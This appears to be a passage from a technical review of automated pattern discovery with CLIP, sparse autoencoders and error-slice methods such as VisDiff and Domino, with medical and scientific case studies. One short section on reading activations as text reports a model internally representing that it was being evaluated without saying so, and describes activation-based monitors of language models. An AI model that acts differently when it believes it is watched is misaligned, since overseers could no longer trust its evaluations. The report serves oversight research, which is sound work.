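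VisDiff draws 20 random images from each set, captions them with one model and asks GPT-4 for phrases that describe how the two lists of captions differ. After several draws, it tests every phrase on all the images. CLIP measures how well each image matches a phrase. The phrase's score is the AUROC, the share of cross-set pairs in which the image from the first set matches better. This is the fraction $U/(n_1n_2)$ from the butterfly test, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A significance test removes phrases that do not separate the sets.

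Dunlap and colleagues tested the method on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 50 subtle differences, such as people practising yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there, the first phrase scored 61% on average and the best of the first five scored 80%, with half marks for partial matches. When they swapped 30% of the images between the sets, the first phrase still scored 49%. When they swapped half, which left no difference to find, it scored nearly zero. This last test is not quite a null baseline, because a confident false description scores zero, the same as no description.

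In its most interesting result, VisDiff compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It described the newer version as producing more vivid colours and more pictures with frames or borders, a tendency nobody had reported before. The researchers then checked these descriptions without relying on CLIP or a language model, by measuring colour saturation and using edge detection to look for borders. Both measurements supported the descriptions.

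VisDiff can name only differences that appear in the captions, which leave out a great deal. CLIP then has to recognise a difference to rank it. If the clusters also came from CLIP, a high score shows that the phrase fits CLIP's embeddings, but a different property that CLIP embeds similarly could produce the same score.

Automated agents add further rounds of testing. MAIA, introduced by MIT researchers in 2024, gives a vision-language model access to the images that activate a unit most strongly and to tools for generating and editing pictures. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, the model can generate a picture of a man wearing one, remove the tie and measure the unit's response to both pictures. The output is a description supported by a record of experiments. An agent can still stop too early, after testing only cases that support its first hypothesis. It also requests images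 in words, so it has trouble testing a pattern it cannot describe.

### Scoring a name on unseen images

A good name should let someone predict which new images will activate the feature. To test this, the analyst sets aside images that were not used to choose the name. A person or model given only the name then judges whether it applies to each image, and the analyst compares these judgements with how strongly the feature activates on each one. Chiaburu and colleagues used a version of this test in which a language model predicted the strengths from captions.

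The choice of test images can decide the result. Suppose a feature is active for juvenile gulls and nothing else, and the test set has 1,000 images, including 40 juvenile gulls and 60 adults. Ten of the juveniles are in flight. Precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating images that fit the name:

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall | AUROC, all images | AUROC, gulls only |
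|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 40% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Juvenile gull | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Juvenile gull in flight | 100% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

"Gull" scores 0.97 on the full set because 900 of the images are not gulls and are easy to reject. Among gulls alone it does no better than chance, which shows that the name misses the pattern. A fair test therefore needs many near misses, and choosing them requires some idea of the rival explanations.

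The judge should also be independent of the encoder that produced the feature, although this can make the results worse. In VisDiff's hardest test, replacing CLIP as the judge with a model that answered yes or no about each image lowered the score for the first phrase from 61% to 38%. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage mainly to its continuous scores. It is therefore worth having people check some of the judgements.

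### Finding unexpected cues

Dreyer and colleagues made use of bad matches by searching for features that influence CLIP's output but fit no expected name. They averaged the embeddings of each feature's strongest images and compared the result with the category names in a large version of ImageNet, using a separate small CLIP model:

$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar{x}_j,t)-\cos(\bar{x}_j,t_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the average, $t$ is the name's embedding, and $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of an empty text. If the score is negative, the name fits worse than the empty text.

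They then estimated each feature's contribution to *y*, the similarity between an image and a text, which is the amount by which *y* would fall if the feature's strength $f_j$ were zero:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{f_j=0}\approx f_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j}$$

The approximation on the right avoids rerunning the calculation for every feature. As a check, the researchers switched features off in order of estimated contribution, which lowered CLIP's scores faster than any other ordering they tried.

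Many features matched no category name well, including ones for clip art, scenes from video games and US states. These concepts are familiar, but the labels did not include them. A feature's low similarity to the category names is a weak signal by itself, because Rao and colleagues found that these features often have no theme. Better candidates for unlabelled patterns combine low similarity with a large contribution, and the images that activate them most strongly clearly resemble one another.

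In a second search, Dreyer and colleagues looked at images that CLIP confidently matched to the wrong category. They inspected by hand any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for true members of that category. They found over 220 failures of four kinds, which came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and objects that often appear with the category. Larger models did better but still had these problems.

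In their medical example, the researchers trained a simple classifier on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin images to separate melanoma from other lesions. Two of the most influential features responded to a red or pink tint in the background, which the classifier treated as a sign that the lesion was not melanoma. The name "red tint" came from looking at pictures, so the researchers tested it by adding red to the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, which confirmed that the classifier was using the tint. When they retrained the classifier with random variation along the direction of one of the features, the drop in melanoma accuracy shrank from about 21 points to 5.

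### People's groupings and CLIP's

People often describe the same collection differently, which makes names harder to judge. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people 100 generated pictures of workers in different occupations. They arranged the pictures on a large touch table and wrote down what the pictures had in common or how they differed, apart from the occupations. This produced 343 distinct concepts. About 60% were each mentioned by only one person, and none was mentioned by all 20. Eleven, including tattoos and sirens, did not appear in any picture, so people also name things they expect to see.

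Most participants organised their concepts by property, such as hair colour, and then listed each property's values. An image could have a value for each property, so this scheme is closer to a set of SAE features than to a single clustering.

Crowd workers then judged which concepts applied to which images, and the researchers compared these judgements with a small CLIP model's similarity scores. For the typical participant, the scores separated the images that fitted a concept from the rest, with at least a moderate effect, for only 20% of concepts. This figure is low partly because many of the concepts were rare. With 100 images, a concept that appears in three or fewer cannot reach the threshold even if CLIP ranks those images first. CLIP's results on the 24 most popular concepts are more informative. It succeeded with 15 of them, including "female" and "glasses", but not with "male",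 the most popular of all.

CLIP separated concepts better when it used image embeddings alone, without matching images to words. Eschner and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, where the images for 32 of the 343 concepts formed visibly separate groups. The typical participant had separated five concepts on the table. Images with pipes formed a group on the map, and five people had also grouped them, but CLIP could not reliably match the word "pipes" to those images. An analyst who relied on the nearest text could therefore misname a group that people would recognise at once. The study used a map rather than a clustering algorithm, and a newer encoder might match words better.

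### Reading activations as text

Recent work on language models explains activations without the word list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written explanation and another to turn the explanation back into the activation. Like an SAE, the pair learns to reconstruct its input, but it encodes that input as ordinary sentences instead of a sparse list of feature strengths.

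Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations, so a false statement could survive if it improves the second model's reconstruction or does not worsen it. Even so, the explanations became more informative during training in all three models tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated without saying so, and the researchers corroborated this with independent methods.

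In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on the J++ lens, which reads out single words from a language model's intermediate layers. To improve these readings, the method clusters the activations at each layer, estimates separately for each cluster how its activations affect the model's output, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It also filters out spurious words.

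Extending these methods to image encoders would require a separate language model that learns to describe the encoder's activations. An encoder such as CLIP's cannot generate text, so a copy of it could not produce the explanations. If the language model learned from captions, it would probably have trouble with details that captions leave out, as VisDiff does.

Anthropic already uses text-based readings of activations in monitors for its language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift in the company's research from fully explaining networks to safety work with nearer-term benefits, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team is finding the translation of activations into text tractable, but does not yet consider it reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

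## Finding groups of errors in a classifier

A multimodal encoder can also help people examine another model. Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph contains a bird, and someone has checked its answers on a test set. An analyst can embed the test photographs with CLIP, cluster them using both the embeddings and the classifier's mistakes, and look for kinds of photograph it often gets wrong. Researchers call this slice discovery, and a recognisable group with a high error rate an error slice. Error slices are easier to check than most patterns, because anyone who can describe the group can collect more matching photographs and measure the classifier's error rate on them.

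### How an average hides a group

Suppose the classifier gets 5% of 10,000 test photographs wrong, but 40% of the 300 that show birds at dusk:

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds at dusk | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 380 | 3.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The overall accuracy of 95% does not reveal the problem. It would rise only to 96.1% if the classifier were as accurate at dusk as at other times.

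If the test set recorded the time of day, counting the errors at each time would expose the problem. Without that label, an analyst could look through the errors, but only 24% of them come from the dusk photographs, or about five in a random sample of 20. Clusters also include photographs that the classifier got right, so the analyst can compare error rates between groups. A cluster of exactly the dusk photographs would have eight times the average error rate. But if k-means mixed them with 1,200 other photographs, the cluster's error rate would be only 11%, which is a reason to let the errors influence the clustering.

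### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that later work often uses for comparison. It first embeds the inputs with a multimodal encoder, which is CLIP for photographs. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity (EEG), the researchers trained encoders on the X-rays or recordings paired with doctors' reports. PCA reduces long embeddings to 128 dimensions.

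Domino then fits a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions together, by maximising

$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ is cluster *j*, $z_i$ is the embedding of input *i*, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction. Each cluster has its own Gaussian distribution of embeddings and its own frequencies of true labels and predictions.

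The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the clustering. When γ is 0, they have no effect and the model is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Suppose two clusters contain only birds, and the classifier misses 40% of the birds in the dusk cluster and 4% of those in the other. For a bird that the classifier missed, the prediction multiplies the odds of the dusk cluster by 10 when γ is 1, and by ten billion when γ is 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. The weight has to be large because the embedding also changes the odds by large factors. If a bird lies at the centre of one cluster and 0.6 standard deviations from the centre of the other along each of 128 dimensions, its embedding multiplies the odds of the nearer cluster by about ten billion.

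A high γ also pushes birds that the classifier got right towards the other cluster. Their predictions favour that cluster by a factor of 1.6 when γ is 1 and 110 when γ is 10. Correctly classified dusk birds may therefore end up there, which would make the classifier look worse at dusk than it is. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the clusters seem incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors.

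Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. To describe a cluster, it takes the cluster's average embedding and subtracts the average for its most common class, so that the description of the dusk birds is not just "bird". It then picks the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For one set of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia.

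### Tests with known faults

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers with known faults. To create these faults, they made a group rare in the training data, made a label correlate with something irrelevant, or gave many members of a group wrong labels. Each classifier had to be at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the chosen group. The main score, precision at 10, is the share of the best-matching cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the group.

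Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault. The name was among its top ten descriptions in 49% to 57% of cases.

When the researchers simulated a classifier's predictions for photographs, embeddings from CLIP, a multimodal encoder, gave an average precision of 0.57, nine points higher than those from an image-only encoder. With classifiers they had trained, the two encoders did equally well. For errors caused by correlations, grouping photographs by true label and prediction worked better than the mixture model. If a bird classifier relies on sky, for example, most of its false positives will be photographs of sky without birds, so this grouping already puts them together and clustering adds little.

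A classifier may have several faults, so these tests cannot show whether an unexpected cluster is a false alarm or a fault that nobody planted. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, generated pictures of simple shapes and trained 100 classifiers to detect squares, mislabelling the training images in one to three groups. They knew every fault, so they could count false discoveries. They counted a group as found if the clusters with at least 80% of their images in that group together contained at least 80% of the group's images. In a second test with photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

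| Method | Groups found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed themselves, reduces the classifier's own activations to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence and clusters the result. Its success suggests that a multimodal encoder is not essential for finding errors, although the encoder's text half is still useful for describing them. All the methods did worse with photographs even though the criteria were looser. They also found fewer groups when a classifier had more faults, often because they merged two faults into one cluster.

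Results on chest X-rays are similarly mixed. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, ran Domino's mixture model on embeddings from a biomedical version of CLIP. They compared its precision with the share of all misclassified X-rays that came from the affected group, a baseline that uses no clustering. When side views were rare in training, precision was 0.62 with image embeddings, against a baseline of 0.30. Embeddings of the recorded metadata alone reached 0.91, because the metadata include the view. When the group had wrong training labels, image embeddings scored 0.667 and the baseline 0.672. The affected group made up 20% of every test set, so a smaller group would presumably be harder to find.

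### Whether people reach the right conclusions

Someone has to work out what a cluster contains before a company can act on it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down the kind of image the model seemed to fail on. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's errors.

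The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on those images than on images of the same object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. The tested descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but about a quarter of the conclusions people drew from it were wrong.

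Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the cluster looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters. These results matter for unlabelled patterns in general, because researchers often treat a common theme in a few images as evidence that a pattern is real.

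A coherent cluster can mislead, as an example from Plumb and colleagues shows. If a classifier is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier seem to fail on all such photographs. A high γ can have this effect. The remedy is to look for every image that fits the cluster's description, including those that the classifier got right. *SemSlicer*, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), does this for descriptions that a person supplies, so it complements clustering.

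### Describing the images before grouping them

Many newer methods describe the images before looking for groups, rather than after. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue that CLIP embeddings mix too many properties for clusters to be coherent, and cite automatic descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". Their system asks a multimodal language model for properties that might affect a classifier, such as lighting or whether something hides part of the object. It labels every image for each property, then searches for combinations of labels with high error rates. It found about 500 error groups for CLIP itself.

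The search keeps groups with as few as ten images, so some may have high error rates by chance. If a classifier misclassifies 5% of images at random, a group of ten has a 9% chance of containing at least two errors. Among 1,000 such groups, about 86 would have an error rate of 20% or more, so the groups need checking on new images.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose explanations for a classifier's errors. It subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images in a class from that of the correctly classified ones, and retrieves the captions or medical reports closest to the difference. The language model uses this text to generate hypotheses about what the classifier may depend on, such as a chest tube when diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the hypotheses depend on what people wrote down. The system then compares error rates on images with and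 without the proposed property. On medical images, its precision at 10 was 50% better than that of Domino and another clustering method.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, instead use classifiers that first predict a list of named properties and then choose a class from those properties alone. CB-SLICE clusters the errors according to the predicted properties. These are the precisions at 10 for one version of the classifiers:

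| Dataset | K-means | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or out | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

K-means, which ignores errors, did very badly. Domino's scores overstate the quality of its clusters because the measure covers only ten images. For the birds, about seven of the ten belonged to the affected group, compared with only 17% of the whole cluster. CB-SLICE had the advantage of clustering only errors, where an affected group is much more common (24% instead of 3% in the dusk example). It also started with a list of properties that included those behind the faults, such as the background. It can reveal an unexpected combination of listed properties, but not a property that nobody listed.

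Konforti and colleagues also found a group of women the classifier had mistaken for men. Domino's explanation of the errors was "man", which repeats the mistake without explaining it.

SAE features can also be used to group inputs. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by a text classifier's errors on the inputs that activate them. For images, *ConceptScope* (2025) uses an SAE to sort test photographs by the concepts they contain. It recovered the known dependence on background in the bird dataset and found unannotated biases in ImageNet. *FailSAE* (2026) uses SAE features to predict when a vision–language model will fail. One photograph can activate several features, so two faults that affect the same photographs can remain separate, whereas clustering would merge them.

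Most of these tests use faults that the researchers planted or already knew about, which may be easier to find than natural ones. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark of naturally occurring errors in object detection, which experts grouped and marked in the images. In its method, a language model proposes patterns of failure and a vision–language model checks them in the relevant part of each image.

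### When the encoder has the same blind spot

Clustering can separate a group only if the encoder embeds it differently from other inputs. Suppose the bird classifier failed on birds facing left instead of birds at dusk, and CLIP gave left-facing and right-facing birds the same embeddings. A cluster of 1,500 photographs that included the 300 affected birds would still have an error rate of 11%, but splitting it further would not help, because every piece would have about the same rate. Domino could still group the errors, since it uses the predictions, and a person might notice that most of the birds faced left. Domino's text description would not mention direction, because the embeddings do not encode it.

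CLIP has blind spots of this kind. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) reports a search for pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The researchers wrote questions about the visible differences in 150 of these pairs, such as which way a dog faces, and people answered 95.7% correctly. The differences fell into nine types, including orientation, number, viewpoint and whether a specific detail is present.

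In a related test, encoders had to match both photographs in a pair to the right descriptions. The original CLIP did this for 19% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Its score is low partly because the pairs were chosen from ones CLIP confuses, so the scores of other encoders are more informative. The best of them reached 39%, and none exceeded 27% on orientation. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports better results after further training aimed at visual detail.

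The missing details are often present elsewhere in the encoder. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that reads the patch activations of the same, unchanged CLIP image encoder. On pairs of photographs that differed in whether one object was to the left or right of another, CLIP matched 1.9% of pairs correctly and LLaVA-1.5 matched 93.2%. A version trained to read only the class token scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that read all the patches. An analyst who suspects a fault involving position should therefore try patch activations and keep track of where each patch was, since averaging them discards the arrangement.

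A difference can also be present in the embedding but too small to affect the clusters. For example, CLIP often confuses real objects with look-alikes. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that averaging the difference between their embeddings over several categories gives a direction that helps separate them in other categories. Finding that direction required labelled examples, so this method helps only once someone suspects the distinction.

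Using the classifier's own activations can avoid some of CLIP's blind spots. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, methods that used these activations were less sensitive to which property defined a fault than methods that used another encoder, although all of them performed poorly on faults defined by position. Using the activations helps little if the classifier is itself built on CLIP embeddings, because the activations are then computed from the same limited information.

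The encoder may be weakest on the groups that an audit should find. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) reports that 25 versions of CLIP were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on photographs from blind and low-vision people than on photographs from the web. In cluttered scenes, they recognised 26% of objects related to disability and 51% of other objects. Whether the image or the text encoder causes these errors, CLIP's descriptions are more likely to be wrong for groups on which the classifier may already perform poorly.

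## What has been found in science and medicine

Researchers have used clusters and features to look for new patterns in brains, patients, tissue, cells, proteins and chess. Most of what they found was already familiar to specialists. Only three of the nine main cases here used a multimodal encoder. The others used encoders for one kind of data, but the clustering and decomposition work the same way.

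### Information that experts do not see

Eye doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs from about 284,000 patients and found that it could predict sex. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

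In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even though radiologists cannot see it in the images. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including body mass index and differences in disease, but these factors predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks could still predict race when the researchers cropped the images or added noise.

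All of these networks learned from labels, so nobody discovered sex or race by clustering, and none of the networks was multimodal. The results show that medical images contain information experts do not see, but they do not show which visual details carry it. A clustering algorithm could therefore group X-rays by race, as it could by camera type, without anyone noticing.

### Shared concepts in the brain

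Efird, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and Their Negations in the Brain*, used CLIP to look for brain areas that respond to the same kinds of picture in different people. Eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers could not compare the responses directly because most of the photographs were different for each person and no two brains have quite the same layout.

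Instead, they trained a linear model for each person to predict a photograph's CLIP embedding from the brain's response to it, using the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i x_i\,w_i$$

$x_i$ is the response of voxel *i*, measured relative to its baseline, and $w_i$ is a vector of 512 numbers learned in training. A strong response moves the prediction in the direction of $w_i$, so this vector describes the kind of picture that the voxel's activity indicates. The learned vectors depend partly on the random starting values, so the researchers trained each model 50 times and averaged the vectors.

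They then clustered these voxel vectors, not the photographs, using a modified version of DBSCAN. A voxel was a core point only if voxels from at least three other people lay within the radius, so every cluster included at least four of the eight people. To interpret a cluster, they looked at photographs not used in training, choosing those whose predicted embeddings were closest to the centroid and those closest to the opposite direction.

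Several clusters matched known brain areas. One responded to faces and lay mainly in the fusiform face area, which neuroscientists described in 1997. Two others distinguished horizontal from vertical lines. The opposite photographs were sometimes more informative than the closest ones. For example, one cluster probably reflects colour rather than food. Most of its closest photographs showed food, but some showed other colourful things, and the opposite photographs were all in shades of grey.

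The voxels in a cluster usually formed continuous patches in similar places in different people, even though the algorithm did not use the voxels' locations. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar signals, which could explain a patch within one brain but not the agreement between brains. That agreement is good evidence that the clusters are more than noise.

Efird and colleagues also report areas that respond to legs and hands, to the number of objects in a picture, and to close or distant views. They describe these findings as new, but the findings mostly refine earlier work. The researchers cite a 2010 study of separate responses to hands, several studies linking the same region to quantities, and others that found responses to close objects in similar areas.

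The photographs closest to the number cluster showed repeated objects, people or animals, and the opposite ones showed a single object or individual. However, the cluster may reflect the kind of scene rather than the number of objects. It includes voxels in an area known for responding to places, and groups of things may appear in different kinds of scene from single things. An experiment could settle this by changing the number of objects and keeping everything else the same. Efird and colleagues did not run one, and they say their method does not replace experiments designed to test a hypothesis.

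### Groups of sepsis patients

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Patients differ so much that doctors have long suspected sepsis is several conditions. In *A multimodal embedding model for sepsis data representation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for groups among 19,526 patients at four centres of a hospital in Guangdong, China.

The multimodal encoder combines 48 measurements with text from microbiological test results and radiologists' reports on CT scans. One network processes the measurements, another processes the text, and the model joins their outputs into one vector. In training, each patient's data passes through the encoder twice, with different units switched off at random, and the contrastive loss treats the two resulting vectors as a matching pair. CLIP instead matches one kind of data to another.

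K-means with four clusters gave the groups below. The laboratory values are medians. C-reactive protein rises with inflammation, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail.

| Name given to the group | Patients | C-reactive protein (mg/L) | Creatinine (μmol/L) | Platelets (billion/L) | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High inflammation | 4,478 | 173 | 89 | 137 | 9.5% |
| Low inflammation | 5,612 | 28 | 81 | 146 | 6.3% |
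| Intermediate | 5,179 | 69 | 79 | 295 | 9.4% |
| Multiple organ failure | 4,257 | 50 | 229 | 150 | 14.3% |

The groups overlapped a great deal, with an average silhouette score of only 0.14, but they were fairly reproducible. When the researchers repeated the clustering on random samples of 80% of the patients, the adjusted Rand index averaged 0.83.

"Intermediate" seems a poor name for the third group. Its platelet count was about twice that of the other groups, and three quarters of its patients had more platelets than three quarters of the patients in any other group. Its score for heart and circulation problems was close to zero (0.11, compared with 1.18 or more in the other groups). These two measures would be a better starting point than the name for working out what is distinctive about these patients.

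Differences in laboratory results cannot confirm the groups, because the encoder used those results to form them. Deaths are a better check because they were not an input, although the inputs included organ-failure scores that predict death. The group with multiple organ failure also resembles one that an earlier study described. Doctors therefore already knew about most of this structure, even though it was absent from the labels.

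Liu and colleagues' more original claim concerns Xuebijing, a herbal injection that many Chinese hospitals give for sepsis. They matched 2,682 patients who received it with 2,682 similar patients who did not, and found no difference in deaths overall or in three of the groups. In the high-inflammation group, the odds of dying were 34% lower with the drug (95% confidence interval: 5% to 55% lower).

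If this holds up, it would be a useful and previously unknown pattern, but the evidence is weak. The interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which is above the 0.0125 threshold given by the simplest correction for testing four groups. The doctors also chose who received the drug, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues call for trials to establish whether the drug works.

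They did not check whether the same four groups appear at another hospital, but they did test how well the embeddings predicted death within 28 days there. The average AUROC was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 of a simple model that used only the measurements. It was 0.82 on new patients from the original hospital, and this drop is a reason to doubt that the groups would carry over unchanged.

*Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* (2026) describes six groups, where Liu and colleagues found four. It finds the six in both a Dutch and an American database, the kind of check that Liu and colleagues postponed. Its encoder was trained to predict clinical outcomes, so the groups were not found entirely without labels. The two studies used different patients, measurements and training methods, any of which could explain the different number of groups.

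### Cancer types in combined records

In *HONeYBEE*, Tripathi, Waqas and colleagues (2025) introduced software that combines a cancer patient's clinical records, pathology reports, scans, tissue images and molecular measurements. A separate encoder turns each kind of data into a vector. The software then joins the vectors end to end, averages them, or multiplies every number in one by every number in another. One of its intended uses is clustering patients.

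The researchers tested it on more than 11,400 patients with 33 types of cancer. Embeddings of the clinical data gave the best results of any single kind of data. Using them, the researchers identified the type of cancer with 98.5% accuracy, and when they searched for the ten patients most similar to a given one, 96.4% of the results were correct matches. These results are not very surprising, because clinical records often state the type of cancer or where it started. Adding other kinds of data improved survival predictions for some cancers.

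*Pooling multimodal cancer data across unaligned embedding spaces maintains tumor of origin* (2026) reports a direct test of clustering on vectors from encoders that were not trained to share a space. A Gaussian mixture recovered the cancer types with 45% accuracy and an adjusted Rand index of 0.24. With fewer samples per patient, the index was 0.07. The cancer types did not form compact clusters even in the higher-scoring version.

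Both are rediscovery tests, like the earlier ones on fish and butterflies. They show that combined embeddings retain information about cancer type, but neither identified a new group of patients.

### Tissue patterns without annotations

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. In *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning on unannotated pathology slides*, Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in such slides without using any labels. They cut images of the slides into small tiles and trained an encoder on the tiles alone, so it was not multimodal. They then grouped its activations with the Leiden algorithm.

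In lung cancer, the clusters matched tumour types and growth patterns that pathologists recognise. The researchers described each patient by the share of tiles in each cluster, and found that these shares were related to survival and to the activity of immune genes, measured in the same tumours by other laboratory methods. The researchers checked their results on a separate set of patients from New York University.

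For most of these patterns, nobody had recorded which parts of each slide they appeared in. This is one of the better-supported cases because the link with survival was also found in a second set of patients. Pathology encoders can also represent which hospital prepared a slide, a problem covered in the next section.

### Cells that escaped a gene knockout

Drug researchers often switch off a gene in cells and photograph the result, but the changes can be hard to see or describe. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) broke down the activations of an encoder for such pictures into 8,192 features. The encoder learned from microscope images alone, by filling in hidden parts, so it was not multimodal. The researchers chose it partly because most earlier successes with SAEs came from models trained on text, in areas that people already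 understood well.

Healthy cells vary too, for example as they grow and divide, and this variation can swamp the effect of a gene. The researchers therefore rescaled the activations using pictures of untreated cells:

$$\tilde{x}=W(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average activation of untreated cells, and *W* is a matrix that rescales activations so that those of untreated cells have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose untreated cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and switching off a gene moves the activation by 3 along both. After rescaling, the shift is 0.3 along the first direction and 3 along the second, where it is easy to detect.

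They also replaced the SAE's encoder with a 20-round search. Each round picks the five features that best match the activation, calculates their strengths and subtracts their contribution. The next round searches what remains, so a few dominant features cannot keep the others from being picked. After rescaling, only 341 of the 8,192 features were almost never active, compared with 8,026 in a TopK SAE.

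Some features responded to faults such as stray light, and others to cell types or the effects of particular genes. The researchers compared the features with 964 measurements that experts had designed by hand for this kind of picture. The features distinguished the effects of different genes almost as well as the measurements did, and both tended to do well on the same genes (a correlation of 0.71).

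Switching off genes that help cells stick together makes cells small, round and isolated, but the procedure doesn't work on every cell. An expert examined 124 cells in five pictures and judged that 31 were unaffected. On a map of the relevant feature's activity, 27 of these 31 cells were dark, and all 93 affected cells were bright.

The labels gave only the gene for each whole picture, so the feature recovered information the labels lacked. The expert could see the difference unaided, so it was not a biological discovery. Identifying such cells automatically would still save a lot of work, but the test was small, covering only five pictures and one feature. Donhauser and colleagues found that their features lost much more information about subtle changes than about obvious ones. This is a serious weakness because unknown patterns are more likely to be subtle.

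### Missing labels for proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and short patterns in the chain, called motifs, often have a particular function. Finding motifs in the laboratory is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one major database contained only about 350 motifs in 2025, and that models trained on such databases inherit their biases.

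Protein language models learn from sequences alone, usually by predicting hidden amino acids. Although they are not multimodal, they learn a good deal about protein structure. According to *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), up to 63% of the strongest links inside such models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

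Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, and compared the features with a database of known sites and motifs. Many features matched. One feature, which responded to a motif called the Nudix box, was strong in a protein whose entry did not list that motif. Another database did list it, so the mismatch revealed a missing label rather than a motif new to biologists.

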